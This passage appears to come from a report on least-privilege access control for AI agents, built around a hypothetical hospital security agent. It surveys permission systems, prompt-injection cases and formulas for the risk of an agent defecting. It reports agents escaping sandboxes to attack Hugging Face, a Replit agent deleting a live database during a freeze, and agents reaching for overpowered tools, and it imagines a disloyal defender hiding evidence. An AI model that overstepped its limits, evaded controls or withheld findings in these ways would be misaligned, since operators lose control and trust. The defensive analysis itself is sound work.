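The defender logs in under its own identity, with a credential that also names the analyst it is working for. If it used the analyst's account, the records would not show which of them had acted, and the hospital could not revoke the defender's access without revoking the analyst's too.

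Software outside the model then gives the defender permission, for the next 20 minutes, to isolate laptop 417 and read its security records. It takes the laptop's number from the original warning, because the defender could choose another machine if it supplied the number itself.

Common login systems cannot easily express such a narrow permission. Many rely on OAuth, a standard that lets one program act on a person's account with another service. An OAuth permission, called a scope, covers a type of action. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of a scope that lets an agent make transfers but cannot limit the agent to sending $100 to Bob. A scope for isolating machines would likewise cover every machine in the hospital.

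When the defender proposes to isolate laptop 417, a checking program checks the action and the laptop's number against the permission, then passes the command on. It would refuse a command to isolate the patient records server, whatever reasons the defender gave. The program also holds the password for the network software, so the defender cannot bypass the check.

Isolation is easy to reverse, so the defender needs no approval for it. Erasing a disk is irreversible, so if the defender concludes that only a full wipe will remove the malware, it must wait for the analyst to approve its request.

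If an agent's permission to isolate a laptop expires after 20 minutes, the laptop stays isolated, so somebody else must be able to reconnect it. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each action from keeping privilege low over time. A system can check every action correctly and still leave the agent with access it has finished using, so expiry needs its own mechanism.

The checking program records every request, including those it refuses, in a log that the defender cannot alter. If the defender were refused access to the payroll server while working on a nurse's laptop, the staff would have good reason to investigate.

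If the defender defects during this task, it can disconnect the laptop for no reason, misuse what it reads there, or leave the laptop connected, which could do serious harm if the malware spreads. But it cannot directly shut down the hospital, as it could with an administrator's account.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also recommends limiting how much data each tool returns and what access a second agent receives when the first delegates part of the job to it. The hospital's software could remove patients' names from the laptop's records before the defender sees them. An agent called in to analyse the malware would not receive permission to isolate machines.

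### Why agents are harder to restrict than ordinary programs

An Android developer writes an app for a fixed purpose and chooses its permissions in advance, and a reviewer can read the code to see whether the app needs them. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for an agent, which receives a request in ordinary language and works out its steps as it goes. In their example, someone asks an agent to comment on issue 745 on GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent needs permission only to open that page and write in the comment box, and nobody could have written that permission before hearing the request.

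The person then asks for a summary of the issue. The system could clear the agent's memory and work out a new permission, which is safe but discards what the agent has learned. If it keeps the memory, that memory includes text from the page, which a stranger may have written to influence the next permission.

The agent can't simply ignore instructions in what it reads, because it sometimes needs them. For example, issue 745 may depend on another issue that a good summary would also cover. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a system that sets a coding agent's maximum authority before it reads any project files, and any helper agents draw their authority from within that maximum. This should suit jobs with predictable limits. Containing malware is less predictable, because the laptop's records may show that the malware has already reached a second machine.

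Even a fully known task may have more than one minimal permission, a problem that *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines. Suppose the defender needs to find out who uses laptop 417. It could read the equipment register, which lists every device's owner, or the login records, which show who logged in where. Either is enough and neither contains the other, so least privilege doesn't determine which one to grant.

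MiniScope, a 2025 permission system, works out which OAuth scopes contain others and uses numerical weights to make the remaining choices. In its simplest form, such a calculation gives each scope a weight and looks for the set with the lowest total that covers every action the task needs. Somebody still has to set the weights, which here means deciding whether it is worse for the defender to read the register or the login records.

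Agents often receive far more access than either choice would give them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding agent connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store code, through a common type of access token. To summarise the open issues in one project, the agent needs two read-only tools. The token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project its user can access. The paper cites a report of an attack that exploited this excess access, in which instructions planted in a public project led an agent to publish its user's private code.

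Agents also tend to pick powerful tools when they have the choice. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios, in which 6 used a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 "skills", add-on packages that extend what an agent can do, and found that 6,590, nearly 10%, took actions beyond what the user's task required.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports a related gap in the agent-building frameworks it audited. By default, these frameworks limit which tools an agent has but do not check each use. If the hospital relied on such defaults, its defender could use the isolation tool on anything.

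### Progent checks every action against a list of rules

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks each tool call an agent makes against a set of rules. Each rule names a tool and can restrict details such as the recipient of a message, and the system blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Ordinary software applies the rules, so the same call under the same rules always gets the same decision.

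In Progent's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. The tasks are to summarise recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace messaging service, so the model proposes rules for reading mail and sending Slack messages. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, a further change limits messages to that name. One of the recent emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox. No rule lets the agent send email, so Progent blocks the attempt and the agent finishes the summary.

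The attacker's email might also fool the model that writes the rules. Progent therefore passes each proposed change to a solver, a program that checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones blocked. If not, the change takes effect immediately. Otherwise it needs approval, so the agent's permissions cannot widen without it. An organisation can have a person decide, or it can automatically refuse or accept every such change, though accepting them all would remove this protection.

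Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and ASB, two public collections of tasks and attacks. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and only 1.0% with it. On ASB, Progent cut the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. They report that agents remained useful in both. Only 6% of rule changes in AgentDojo needed approval.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent controls only tool calls, so an attack that makes an agent give its user false information can still succeed. It adds that people make mistakes when they write rules by hand, and that hostile text could lead the system to relax its rules. Requiring approval for every change that widens the agent's permissions largely addresses the last problem, provided the approver can recognise a hostile request.

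### Hiding dangerous tools until a task needs them

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) proposes hiding risky tools from the agent. An attacker can't trick an agent into deleting an email if the agent has no delete tool at that moment.

The risk-aware causal gating system records what each tool needs before it can run, what it produces and how risky it is. It uses these records to find a chain of tools that leads to the goal, and shows the agent only the tools for the next step. A risky tool also needs authorisation from a trusted step. For example, the tool for transferring money appears only after a separate step has confirmed the payment.

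To favour safer chains, the system scores each one by adding the number of steps to the total risk multiplied by a setting, λ, and picks the lowest score. A low-risk tool counts 0, a medium-risk tool 1 and a high-risk tool 4. A single step with a high-risk tool therefore scores 1 + 4λ, while six low-risk steps score 6. With λ at 2, the single step scores 9, so the system picks the six-step chain. With λ at 0.5, the single step scores 3, so the system picks it instead, but then gets stuck because it does not show the high-risk tool without authorisation.

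Iyer and Babu built 182 tasks around 100 simulated tools. They tested attacks on 80 of these tasks, using three versions of a planted instruction for each. The agent in the main test was a simple program that followed the planted instruction whenever the necessary tool was visible to it.

| Tools the agent could see | Risky tools visible per step | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
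| All of them | 26 | 100% | 100% |
| The ten that best matched the request | 2.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Those that could run at that point | 1.51 | 75% | 100% |
| Those for the next step towards the goal | 0.20 | 25% | 100% |
| The same, with gating (λ = 2) | 0.18 | 0% | 100% |

With λ at 0.5, gating still stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 89% of the tasks and failed half of those that required an authorised risky action. A badly chosen λ would make the system frustrating to use. The attack figures in the last two rows were the same for seven real language models as for the simple program. Gating increased the amount of text the models processed by about 17%.

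The perfect score of zero is less impressive than it looks, because an agent can't use a tool that the software withholds. The 25% also reflects the test's design, since Iyer and Babu put a dangerous shortcut into 20 of the 80 tasks. They acknowledge that they have not yet tried the system on anyone else's tests.

The system could fail at the authorisation step. When Iyer and Babu let planted text forge the authorisation, attacks again succeeded 25% of the time. Their email example has another weakness, because reading the message that the agent has to answer confirms the recipient. The sending tool therefore appears just after the agent has read text that an attacker may have written. Gating does not check the address the agent then uses, but a Progent rule could, so there is good reason to use both.

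### Access on a lease

Parkinson and colleagues propose giving an agent a small amount of permanent access and letting it borrow more from a budget that refills over time. They set out the rules in detail and ran a small simulation, but they have not tested the idea on real agents.

The more powerful the access, the less time an agent can borrow it. Reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administering 9. The maximum lease is 60 minutes divided by the weight, so an agent can borrow reading rights for an hour but writing rights for only 20 minutes. When a lease ends, the software that issued the access withdraws it without needing the agent's cooperation.

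The system also forbids some combinations outright. An agent that has handled both untrusted text and private data cannot get a way to send information out. The ban continues after the agent gives up access to the private data, because the agent may still have that data in its memory.

In the simulation, an attacker's instruction makes a coding agent request access to one private project after another. The agent gets access to eight, but its remaining budget is too small for a ninth. When the budget runs out, it loses access to all eight, after holding each for 11 to 18 minutes. The agent can't publish the code because of the forbidden combination. Its owner sees one request covering 22 more projects instead of 22 separate prompts.

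The budget limits the total access an agent can borrow, whatever the agent does. The simulated agent could hold up to 600 units and gained 5 a minute, so without extra approval it could use at most 900 in an hour, enough for write access to five projects for the whole hour. Parkinson and colleagues stress that the budget limits access, not harm, because an agent can disclose a secret in seconds. They would therefore forbid irreversible actions or require approval for each one.

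Budgets suit a coding agent better than an AI defender. Parkinson and colleagues accept that an attacker could drain the budget, but class this as a loss of availability, not a safety failure. But an intruder who drained the hospital defender's budget with false alarms could then spread through the network, and the defender couldn't stop them.

### A hijacked agent is easier to contain than a defector

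Most tests of permission systems assume a loyal agent and an outsider who tries to trick it. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAGENT, a system that tracks how information moves between agents and tools and blocks forbidden paths. No attack in the paper's tests succeeded. But the paper explicitly assumes that agents exceed their task only when hostile input prompts them, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents exceeded theirs without such input.

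Part of the evidence still applies to defection. A checking program that blocks any attempt to isolate the patient records server will do so whether the defender was tricked or chose to attack. The attack success rates apply less well because they measure attacks that outsiders planted in text. A defector can study the rules, wait for a task that gives it useful access and do harm through actions the rules allow.

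Iyer and Babu's simple program resembles a defector more closely than most stand-ins do, because it never resists the attacker. However, it doesn't plan, and a defector might carry out the trusted steps that unlock a dangerous tool in order to misuse it.

In Progent, a language model writes the first set of rules and the solver checks only later changes, so a disloyal model could write permissive rules at the start. Parkinson and colleagues do treat the model as a possible enemy, so in theory their guarantees cover defection.

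### Whether anyone can work out an agent's reachable access

All these systems control what an agent may do next. An organisation also wants to know what the agent could eventually reach by gaining further rights, which is the question Saltzer and Schroeder asked about O'Hara and file X.

In 1976 the computer scientists Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman asked whether a computer could always determine if an access right could leak. They described a system as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might use, and a list of rights in each cell. A fixed set of commands changes the table. One command might let a file's owner give someone else the right to read it, and another might create a new file. A right leaks if some sequence of commands can put it in a cell that did not have it before.

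They proved that no method can answer this for every system. A designer can write commands that imitate any computer program, using the cells as memory, and that leak the right only if the program stops. A method that always detected leaks would therefore reveal whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no method can do that.

The question does have an answer in more restricted systems, such as one in which each command makes only a single change to the table. It also has an answer when nobody can create new users, programs or files, because the number of possible tables is then finite. That number can still be enormous. With 20 users, 100 files and five kinds of right, the table has 10,000 yes-or-no entries, so there are 2^10,000 possible tables.

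If commands in such a system only add rights, the calculation is easy. Software can keep applying the commands until no new rights appear, which takes at most 10,000 additions. If the commands can also remove rights, an analyst can ignore the removals and get the kind of cautious answer that Miller and Shapiro describe.

A hospital that wants a firm answer about its AI defender therefore has another reason to stop it from creating accounts or other agents. The answer would still cover only the commands in the model, not an unknown software flaw or a password left on the internet.

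### Access gained through other agents

In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) argues that least privilege does not account for what several agents can do together. He proposes an additional test, least autonomy, which also counts what an agent might achieve by influencing others.

One agent can influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Parisel draws an arrow between them if, in addition, their combined permissions span distant enough parts of the organisation. He then assumes that each agent can take every action available to the agents it can reach by following the arrows. This exaggerates what most agents could do, but it suits a first search for dangerous arrangements.

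To measure the distance between two resources, he places the organisation's resources on a tree and finds the smallest unit that contains both. If that unit is D levels below the top, the distance is 1/2^(2D+1), multiplied by a number between 1 and 2 that reflects how sensitive the resources are. In his example, Finance and Engineering both belong to Operations, one level down, so sensitive resources in the two departments are 1/8 × 1.75 = 0.21875 apart. Finance and Legal share only the top unit, so sensitive resources in those two are 1/2 × 1.75 = 0.875 apart.

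Parisel sets a limit of 0.5 for any one agent. Two of his agents are within that limit, at 0.21875 each. The first asks for the release of a restricted resource and writes evidence to a review queue. The second reads that evidence and decides whether to approve the release. The test flags the pair because the first agent can influence the decision on its own request. The hospital would have a similar problem if the defender asked to wipe machines and a second agent approved the wipes after reading only the defender's reports.

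The theory is useful mainly for finding such arrangements before anyone deploys the agents. Parisel has not tested it on a real organisation, and it does not account for the order or timing of actions. It also measures only where resources are, so reading a file and deleting it count as equally far-reaching. Because it works from a list of permitted actions, it would probably not have revealed the danger from OpenAI's test agents.

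### What official guidance recommends

Official guidance broadly favours least privilege for AI agents, but most of it is still only advisory. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority tells developers to limit the tools available to each agent. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology goes further and recommends that agents never use administrator privileges. A hospital could follow that advice and still have a useful security agent if it created a narrower permission to isolate laptops, but many existing systems may not offer such a permission.

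NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in 2026. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence argues that to get the full benefit of agents, organisations must understand how to identify them, check their credentials and decide what they may do. These tasks are harder for agents than for employees, because a system may create an agent for one small job and delete it a minute later. Short-lived credentials suit such agents better than permanent accounts.

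Several parties share responsibility for these limits. The developer can build checks into each tool, but the organisation using the agent decides which accounts to connect and which actions need approval. A cloud company may supply the isolated environment where the agent runs. Standards can help these parties coordinate their controls. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends that an agent start with minimal scopes and request more when it needs them, according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*.

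### Where these limits fall short

A permission system can't stop an agent from doing harm through permitted actions. The hospital's defender may need to read the laptop's records, and a disloyal one could find evidence of an intruder there and say nothing. No checking program would catch this, because the defender took no forbidden action. Someone would have to examine the same records independently to discover what the defender withheld.

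Human approval becomes a weaker safeguard when people are asked for it repeatedly. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but people who almost always say yes may miss the one request they should refuse. Even Progent's low rate could produce many prompts. If a defender's rules changed 5,000 times a day and 6% of the changes needed approval, staff would face 300 decisions daily. Grouping requests would help. Parkinson and colleagues also recommend explaining each request using facts from the permission system, because a hijacked agent's account may be false.

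The software that enforces permissions can have flaws, as OpenAI found when its agents took over the package store that was supposed to keep them off the internet. The software also has to cover every route to the organisation's systems. Parkinson and colleagues call complete coverage their most demanding assumption, because a tool may hold an old credential that the permission system has no record of.

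Stricter limits can also stop legitimate work. In Ji and colleagues' tests, SEAGENT completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent, but an earlier system called IsolateGPT completed up to 34% fewer. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that researchers have no agreed way to compare such systems, and argues that researchers should measure wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

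Permissions also tend to accumulate, as they did at the NSA after 2013. When an agent is repeatedly given the same temporary access, its owner will be tempted to make it permanent. Parkinson and colleagues suggest using software to recommend such additions to the owner, and to recommend removing permanent access that the agent has stopped using. They warn that frequent use shows only that the agent needs the access, not that permanent access is safe.

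## What the cases share, and how the cost of defection grows with access

Before making an AI defender's temporary access permanent, its owner has to weigh the benefit of that access against the harm the defender could do with it. The human and software cases help the owner judge the possible harm, and a short formula compares it with the benefit.

### Eight cases compared

| Case | Access granted | Access reached | Time undetected | Could the victim undo the harm? | Sites affected | Main missing control |
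|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanssen | Reading rights that came with his posts, some of them unusually broad | Files across the FBI, including the hunt for him | About 21 years, on and off | No | The FBI and its partner agencies | Review of access logs |
| Snowden | Administrator rights for moving files | Colleagues' drives and other agencies' documents | About ten months | No | Two classified networks | A second person for transfers to removable storage |
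| Akhter brothers | Customers' databases, until dismissal | The same databases after dismissal | Not reported; the deletions took several hours | Not reported | About 96 databases at one supplier | Revocation at the moment of dismissal |
| Williams | Wide access to a secure network | At least eight exploit components | Up to three years | Only if software makers fix the flaws | One company, and an unknown number of later victims | A second person for transfers |
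| SolarWinds | Monitoring of customers' networks | Customers' Orion servers, then other systems | About nine months | Partly; stolen data stayed stolen | Fewer than 100 hacked, up to 18,000 exposed | Protection of the system that built the updates |
| CrowdStrike | Kernel access and rule updates | The same | None; the crashes were immediate | Mostly, within ten days | 8.5 million computers | Staged release |
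| Replit | Building an application, under a freeze | The live database | Days at most | Yes, by hand | One database | A separate development database |
| OpenAI's agents | Isolated sandboxes and a package store | The internet and Hugging Face's servers | OpenAI made the connection a week after the attack ended | Partly; copied data stayed copied | OpenAI, Hugging Face and accounts at two other companies | Isolation that worked, and a response to early alerts |

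Five of the eight cases were defections. Of the other three, outsiders carried out the SolarWinds attack, and the CrowdStrike crash and the Replit deletion were errors. The table includes all eight because the level of access limited how much damage was possible in each, whatever the cause.

Secrets leaked for months or years, while people soon noticed crashes and deletions. An owner with another copy can usually recover from a deletion, but no owner in the table could make a leaked secret secret again.

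Most of the missing controls were cheap and familiar. OpenAI says that guardrails it already used in its commercial products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. But it is easier to identify the control that would have stopped an attack afterwards than to choose controls in advance, when an organisation has to pay for protection against many attacks that never come.

### Why more privilege does not always mean more harm

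Hanssen, the most damaging spy in FBI history, did almost all of the damage by reading files. His posts gave him unusually broad access to secrets, but he did not need an administrator's power to change systems. Most of the saboteurs that Keeney and colleagues studied received privileged access when they were hired, yet most of the organisations they attacked lost $20,000 or less.

Privilege is power over machines, but the harm an insider can do also depends on what the machines hold and who wants it. The administrator of a server that stores only the canteen menu has more privilege than Hanssen had on ACS, but could do almost no damage. Hanssen could do serious damage just by reading, because he could see the names of some of the FBI's most important sources.

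Formal permissions can mislead in the other direction too. OpenAI's agents started with very little granted access and reached a great deal.

Giving an insider more access never lowers the most harm the insider could do, because the insider can ignore the extra access. It may raise that maximum a lot or not at all, depending on what the insider can already reach.

### The formula and the break-even test

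The simplest way to put a price on this is:

**expected loss = p × H(A)**

Let A be the access an insider can reach, H(A) the most harm the insider could do with it, and p the chance that the insider defects in a given period, such as a year. Most defectors do less harm than they could, so p × H(A) overstates the average loss. The formula works better for comparing two ways of granting access than for predicting next year's losses.

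*Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* (Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2007) uses a formula of the same form, defining the risk of letting someone see a piece of information as the probability of damage multiplied by the value of the damage. An important difference is that the researchers, from IBM and the US Defense Department, calculated the risk of each request separately, whereas H(A) covers everything an insider can reach at once.

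Suppose the organisation is considering one further power. The power has some defensive value, V, over the year, such as the losses it would prevent. It also raises the reachable harm by some amount, ΔH. If p stays the same, the organisation should grant the power only if

**V > p × ΔH**

The break-even p is the added value divided by the added harm, ΔH. A power worth $10,000 a year that adds $1 million of reachable harm breaks even at 1%. If the defender is more likely than that to defect, the expected harm exceeds the power's value.

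The test is attractive because the organisation only has to judge whether p is above or below the break-even figure, without knowing p exactly. For many powers, that figure is so high or so low that the answer is fairly clear.

### A worked example: live systems and backups

The figures in this example are invented. If someone destroys a hospital's live systems, the staff restore them from backups at a cost of $2 million. If someone destroys only the backups, making new ones costs $0.5 million. If someone destroys both, the patient records are lost permanently, at a cost of $200 million. Each insider who can destroy either or both has a 1% chance of defecting in a year.

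| Who holds the two powers | Calculation | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| One holder of both | 1% × $200m | $2,000,000 |
| Two independent holders | 0.01% × $200m + 0.99% × $2m + 0.99% × $0.5m | $44,750 |
| Two copies of one model that always defect together | 1% × $200m | $2,000,000 |

With two independent holders, the chance that both defect is 1% × 1%, or 0.01%, which adds $20,000 to the expected loss. The chance that a given holder defects alone is 1% × 99%, or 0.99%, and the two such cases together add $24,750. Splitting the powers cuts the expected loss by almost 98%, even though it nearly doubles the chance that somebody defects, from 1% to 1.99%.

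The example also shows why an organisation can't assess powers one at a time. The power to delete backups adds $0.5 million of reachable harm for someone with no other access, but $198 million for someone who can already destroy the live systems. Suppose letting the defender delete old backups saves $50,000 of staff time a year. The break-even p is then 10% in the first case and about 0.025%, or one in 4,000, in the second. No developer can currently show that a model's chance of defecting is that low.

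### How many people should hold the keys

The calculation assumed two named holders. Real organisations want several people who can act, so that somebody is always on duty, and each of them might defect. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding guards at nuclear plants may reduce security, partly because any new guard could be working with the attackers.

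Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepts that point but adds that a larger force has enough guards for a two-person rule and can more easily withstand a traitor. If one of five guards facing three attackers changes sides, the defence is in serious trouble, but losing one of 20 guards would make little difference.

Bunn's argument about numbers works for a gunfight but less well for a computer system, where one administrator can wipe a server no matter how many loyal colleagues he has. If each of 20 employees could destroy the live systems and backups alone and had a 1% chance of defecting, the chance that at least one would defect would be about 18%.

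A two-person rule lowers that risk, but perhaps less than one would expect. If any two of the 20 can act together, the chance that the group contains at least two defectors is 1.7%, higher than the 1% chance that a single holder defects. The real danger is smaller, because the two would still have to find each other and agree on a plan. With a pool of five, the chance of at least two defectors is about 0.1%. A two-person rule therefore needs a short list of authorized people.

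A second keyholder may also check less carefully because someone else is checking, a form of what Sagan calls social shirking. In one of his illustrations, a lone guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. Bunn assumed instead that each new guard lowers the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level, and effectiveness no longer fell to zero. Neither had data on how strong the effect is. Bunn suggested collecting some from the mock attacks that nuclear plants already stage.

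### When both keyholders are the same model

Two copies of a model might not always defect together. Let c be the chance that the second defects if the first does. In the hospital example the expected loss is then

**1% × [c × $200m + (1 − c) × $2.5m]**

The $2.5 million is the sum of the two smaller losses, since either copy could defect alone. When c is 1%, the holders are independent and the formula gives $44,750 again. At 10% it gives $222,500, about five times as much, and at 50% just over $1 million. Even a modest tendency to defect together removes much of the benefit of splitting the powers.

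The best public evidence on c for AI agents is probably the Hugging Face attack. METR found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board (58%) joined it. Setting c to 58% in the formula gives a loss of about $1.2 million. The 58% is only a rough guide to c, because the agents encouraged one another and many had impossible tasks. Copies with no way to communicate might agree less often.

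Copies of a model might not need to communicate much to coordinate, however. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) compares language models with people in games where players gain by making the same choice or by making different ones. The models were far better than people at making the same choice but far worse at making different ones. Two copies that were both going to attack might therefore choose the same moment without exchanging a message, though the games did not test anything like this.

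Several studies suggest that the obvious remedy, buying the second defender from another developer, helps less than it should. According to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), models from different providers pick identical wrong answers more often than chance predicts, so counting providers overstates how independent the models are. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which 48 versions of the same program, written by five coding agents running 23 models, shared a substantial number of failures.

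More capable models may be worse in this respect. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, reports that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated with each other than two weak models from the same company. The study leaves open whether the pattern holds outside finance.

All these results concern mistakes, and nobody seems to have measured c for defection. It could be much lower than c for error, because two models can misread the same question without sharing any inclination to turn on their owner. It could also be high if developers train their models in similar ways.

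Agreement between similar models is also weak evidence that an action is safe. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a single hostile prompt can mislead every agent built on the same model, and that their agreement can then be mistaken for confirmation. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* adds that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it. When an AI defender tries to wipe a machine, a person is a better second keyholder than a similar model, and so is a simple program such as a backup store that blocks every deletion for 30 days.

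### A hundred sites with the same defender

Suppose 100 hospitals each use an AI defender with a 1% chance of defecting in a year. The table compares defenders that defect independently with identical ones that defect together.

| In one year | Independent defenders | Identical defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no hospital fails | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that five or more fail | About 0.3% | 1% |
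| Chance that all 100 fail | Practically zero | 1% |

If every failure costs the same, the expected loss is the same for independent and identical defenders. But a hospital that fails alone loses less, because it can send its patients to its neighbours and hire a repair firm that isn't busy. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a failure costs a hospital $2 million when it fails alone and $5 million when every hospital fails at once. Independent defenders cost the group about $2 million a year on average, and identical ones cost $5 million.

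Identical defenders also make a good record less informative. If 100 independent defenders each had a 1% yearly chance of defecting, the chance of ten years without a defection would be about 1 in 23,000. If the defenders were identical, so that they all defect or none do, the chance would be about 90%. A supplier that cites a thousand years of combined service without a betrayal may have only ten years of evidence.

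A single hospital has little reason to care about this, because its own chance of failure is 1% whichever product it buys. The popular product is also probably cheaper and easier to find staff for. The extra harm shows up only in the total across all hospitals, so an insurer, a regulator or the supplier has to add it up.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) puts the failure correlation of agents on a shared model near one. It concludes that a financial firm should add up the agents' possible losses in full, as though all of them failed together. The firm should set a limit for each agent and another for the whole group, because individual limits may not protect it against a joint failure. It should also keep a list of what the agents share, including the model, the standard prompts and the tool definitions, since a change to any of them affects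 every agent.

### Whether wider access makes defection more likely

The formula treats p as fixed, but Hanssen's case suggests that it can depend on access. The Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General thinks he returned to spying in 1985 partly because what he had learned in the Soviet Analytical Unit put him in a position to demand a large payment. The KGB later gave him at least $500,000 in cash, far more than the GRU had paid.

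However, the same inquiry concluded that the personality Hanssen brought to the FBI probably did more to start him spying than anything that happened to him there. He also sought out jobs with access to secrets, so access and defection may be linked partly because people who defect seek access.

If p does rise with access, the break-even test should compare the value of the new power with the increase in expected loss, which is the new p times the new harm minus the old p times the old harm. If the power to delete backups raises the hospital defender's p from 1% to 1.5%, the expected loss rises from $20,000 to $3 million. That is an increase of $2.98 million, compared with $1.98 million if p stays at 1%.

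Some published models replace the fixed p with an insider who weighs gains against risks. *Duplicity Games for Deception Design with an Application to Insider Threat Mitigation* (2020) models an organisation that hides decoy servers, called honeypots, among its real ones. A hostile insider gains by opening a real server and loses by opening a decoy, so he opens a server only if it seems unlikely enough to be a decoy. If his gain is nine times his possible loss, he will open the server unless he thinks the chance of a decoy is above 90%. More valuable servers therefore need more decoys to protect them. In the model, decoys can also deter employees who are merely selfish and whose ordinary use of the servers benefits the organisation.

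*Insider threat modeling* (2019) reviews earlier game-theory models of insider threats and criticises one as oversimplified. Several of them make the conflict between insider and organisation too simple. One of the reviewed models uses a zero-sum game, in which the insider gains exactly what the organisation loses. This doesn't fit the cases here, since Hanssen earned far less than the United States lost through his spying, and the Akhter brothers seem to have gained nothing from the databases they deleted.

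These models are hard to apply to an AI defender, because nobody knows what it would count as a gain. OpenAI's agents wanted to pass a test, and access to Hugging Face looked useful for that. An agent with a different task might have ignored the same servers. It seems reasonable to expect p to rise when access would help with something the agent is already trying to do, but there is no figure for this.

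More access can also go with a lower p, because organisations vet people more carefully before giving them powerful jobs. Cheng and colleagues observe that people with high security clearances are still responsible for most leaks of classified information. This is weaker evidence against vetting than it sounds, since people without clearances have few classified documents to leak.

### Estimating the harm

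H(A) may be even harder to estimate than p. The prosecutors' figure for Williams's thefts leaves out the harm to anyone the buyers attacked. A list of permissions can also miss most of the harm an insider could do, as it would have with OpenAI's agents.

Cheng and colleagues base a document's value on its classification, since officials already grade secrets by the damage disclosure would do. To estimate the probability of misuse, they rank requests by risk, assign higher probabilities to riskier ones, and adjust the probabilities with experience. They admit these are guesses, but argue that every decision about access is a guess and that it is better to make the guess openly.

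A rough estimate is often enough. The break-even p for deleting backups would be about 0.25% if the $198 million in the hospital example were ten times too high, and about 0.0025% if it were ten times too low. An organisation that thinks 1% is a realistic p should refuse the power in either case. If plausible estimates lead to different decisions, the formula isn't enough to decide, and the organisation would do better to look for a way to make the harm reversible.

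### What it costs to withhold access

Refusing every risky power means giving up some value, which the test counts. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a hospital with no night staff has a 10% chance each year of an attack that would cost $3 million, an expected loss of $300,000. A defender that may isolate up to five laptops without asking would stop a third of such attacks, and one that may isolate any machine would stop half. A defender could do $100,000 of harm with the limited power and $20 million with the unlimited one.

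The limited power is worth $100,000 a year, but only if the defender doesn't defect, and it adds $100,000 of harm if the defender does. It therefore breaks even at a p of 50%, and any defender worth installing should have a p below that. Removing the limit is worth another $50,000 and adds $19.9 million of harm, so it breaks even at about 0.25%. At a p of 1%, the hospital should grant the limited power and refuse the unlimited one. Refusing both would cost it $100,000 a year in attacks that the defender could have stopped, less about $1,000 for the risk it avoided.

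The JASON panel, which advises the Defense Department on science, made a similar argument about secrets. It called minimising risk "the wrong metric", according to Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004). The panel wanted the government to decide how many secret documents it could tolerate losing in a year and then share information up to that limit. A limit of zero would stop all operations, because every operation carries some risk.

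The panel also found that strict rules were leading users to work outside the system. For example, the military treated images from Predator drones in Iraq as unclassified and protected them with improvised procedures. Secrecy News noted that the panel had not considered how secrecy serves officials' own interests, which might be the main obstacle to the panel's plan.

Cheng and colleagues turned the idea into a working design. Their system allows requests below a lower risk limit and refuses those above an upper one. Between the two limits, it can grant a request with extra precautions, such as closer auditing, and deduct the risk from the user's personal budget. Managers review what each user achieved with the risk they took and adjust the budget accordingly. Together, the budgets cap the organisation's total estimated risk.

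Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi (2007), in *Trading in Risk*, went further and proposed letting employees buy and sell their allowances. An employee would pay for access when its benefit exceeded the price, and the price would reflect the damage that a little more access could do, so trading would in effect apply the break-even test to every request. In their simulations, the market balanced risk and benefit better than a traditional classification system. They recognised that employees might hoard allowances or buy them with a foreign spy agency's money, and that the problem of measuring risk accurately remained unsolved.

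Budgets of this kind understate risk when powers are more dangerous together than separately. In the hospital example, at a p of 1%, the power to destroy the live systems carries a risk of $20,000 on its own, and the power to destroy the backups carries $5,000. A holder given both would use $25,000 of the budget but create $2 million of risk, 80 times as much. A budget can work for reading documents one at a time, though even documents can be more revealing together. For an AI defender's powers over live systems and backups, the organisation needs to budget for the combined risk or forbid the combination.

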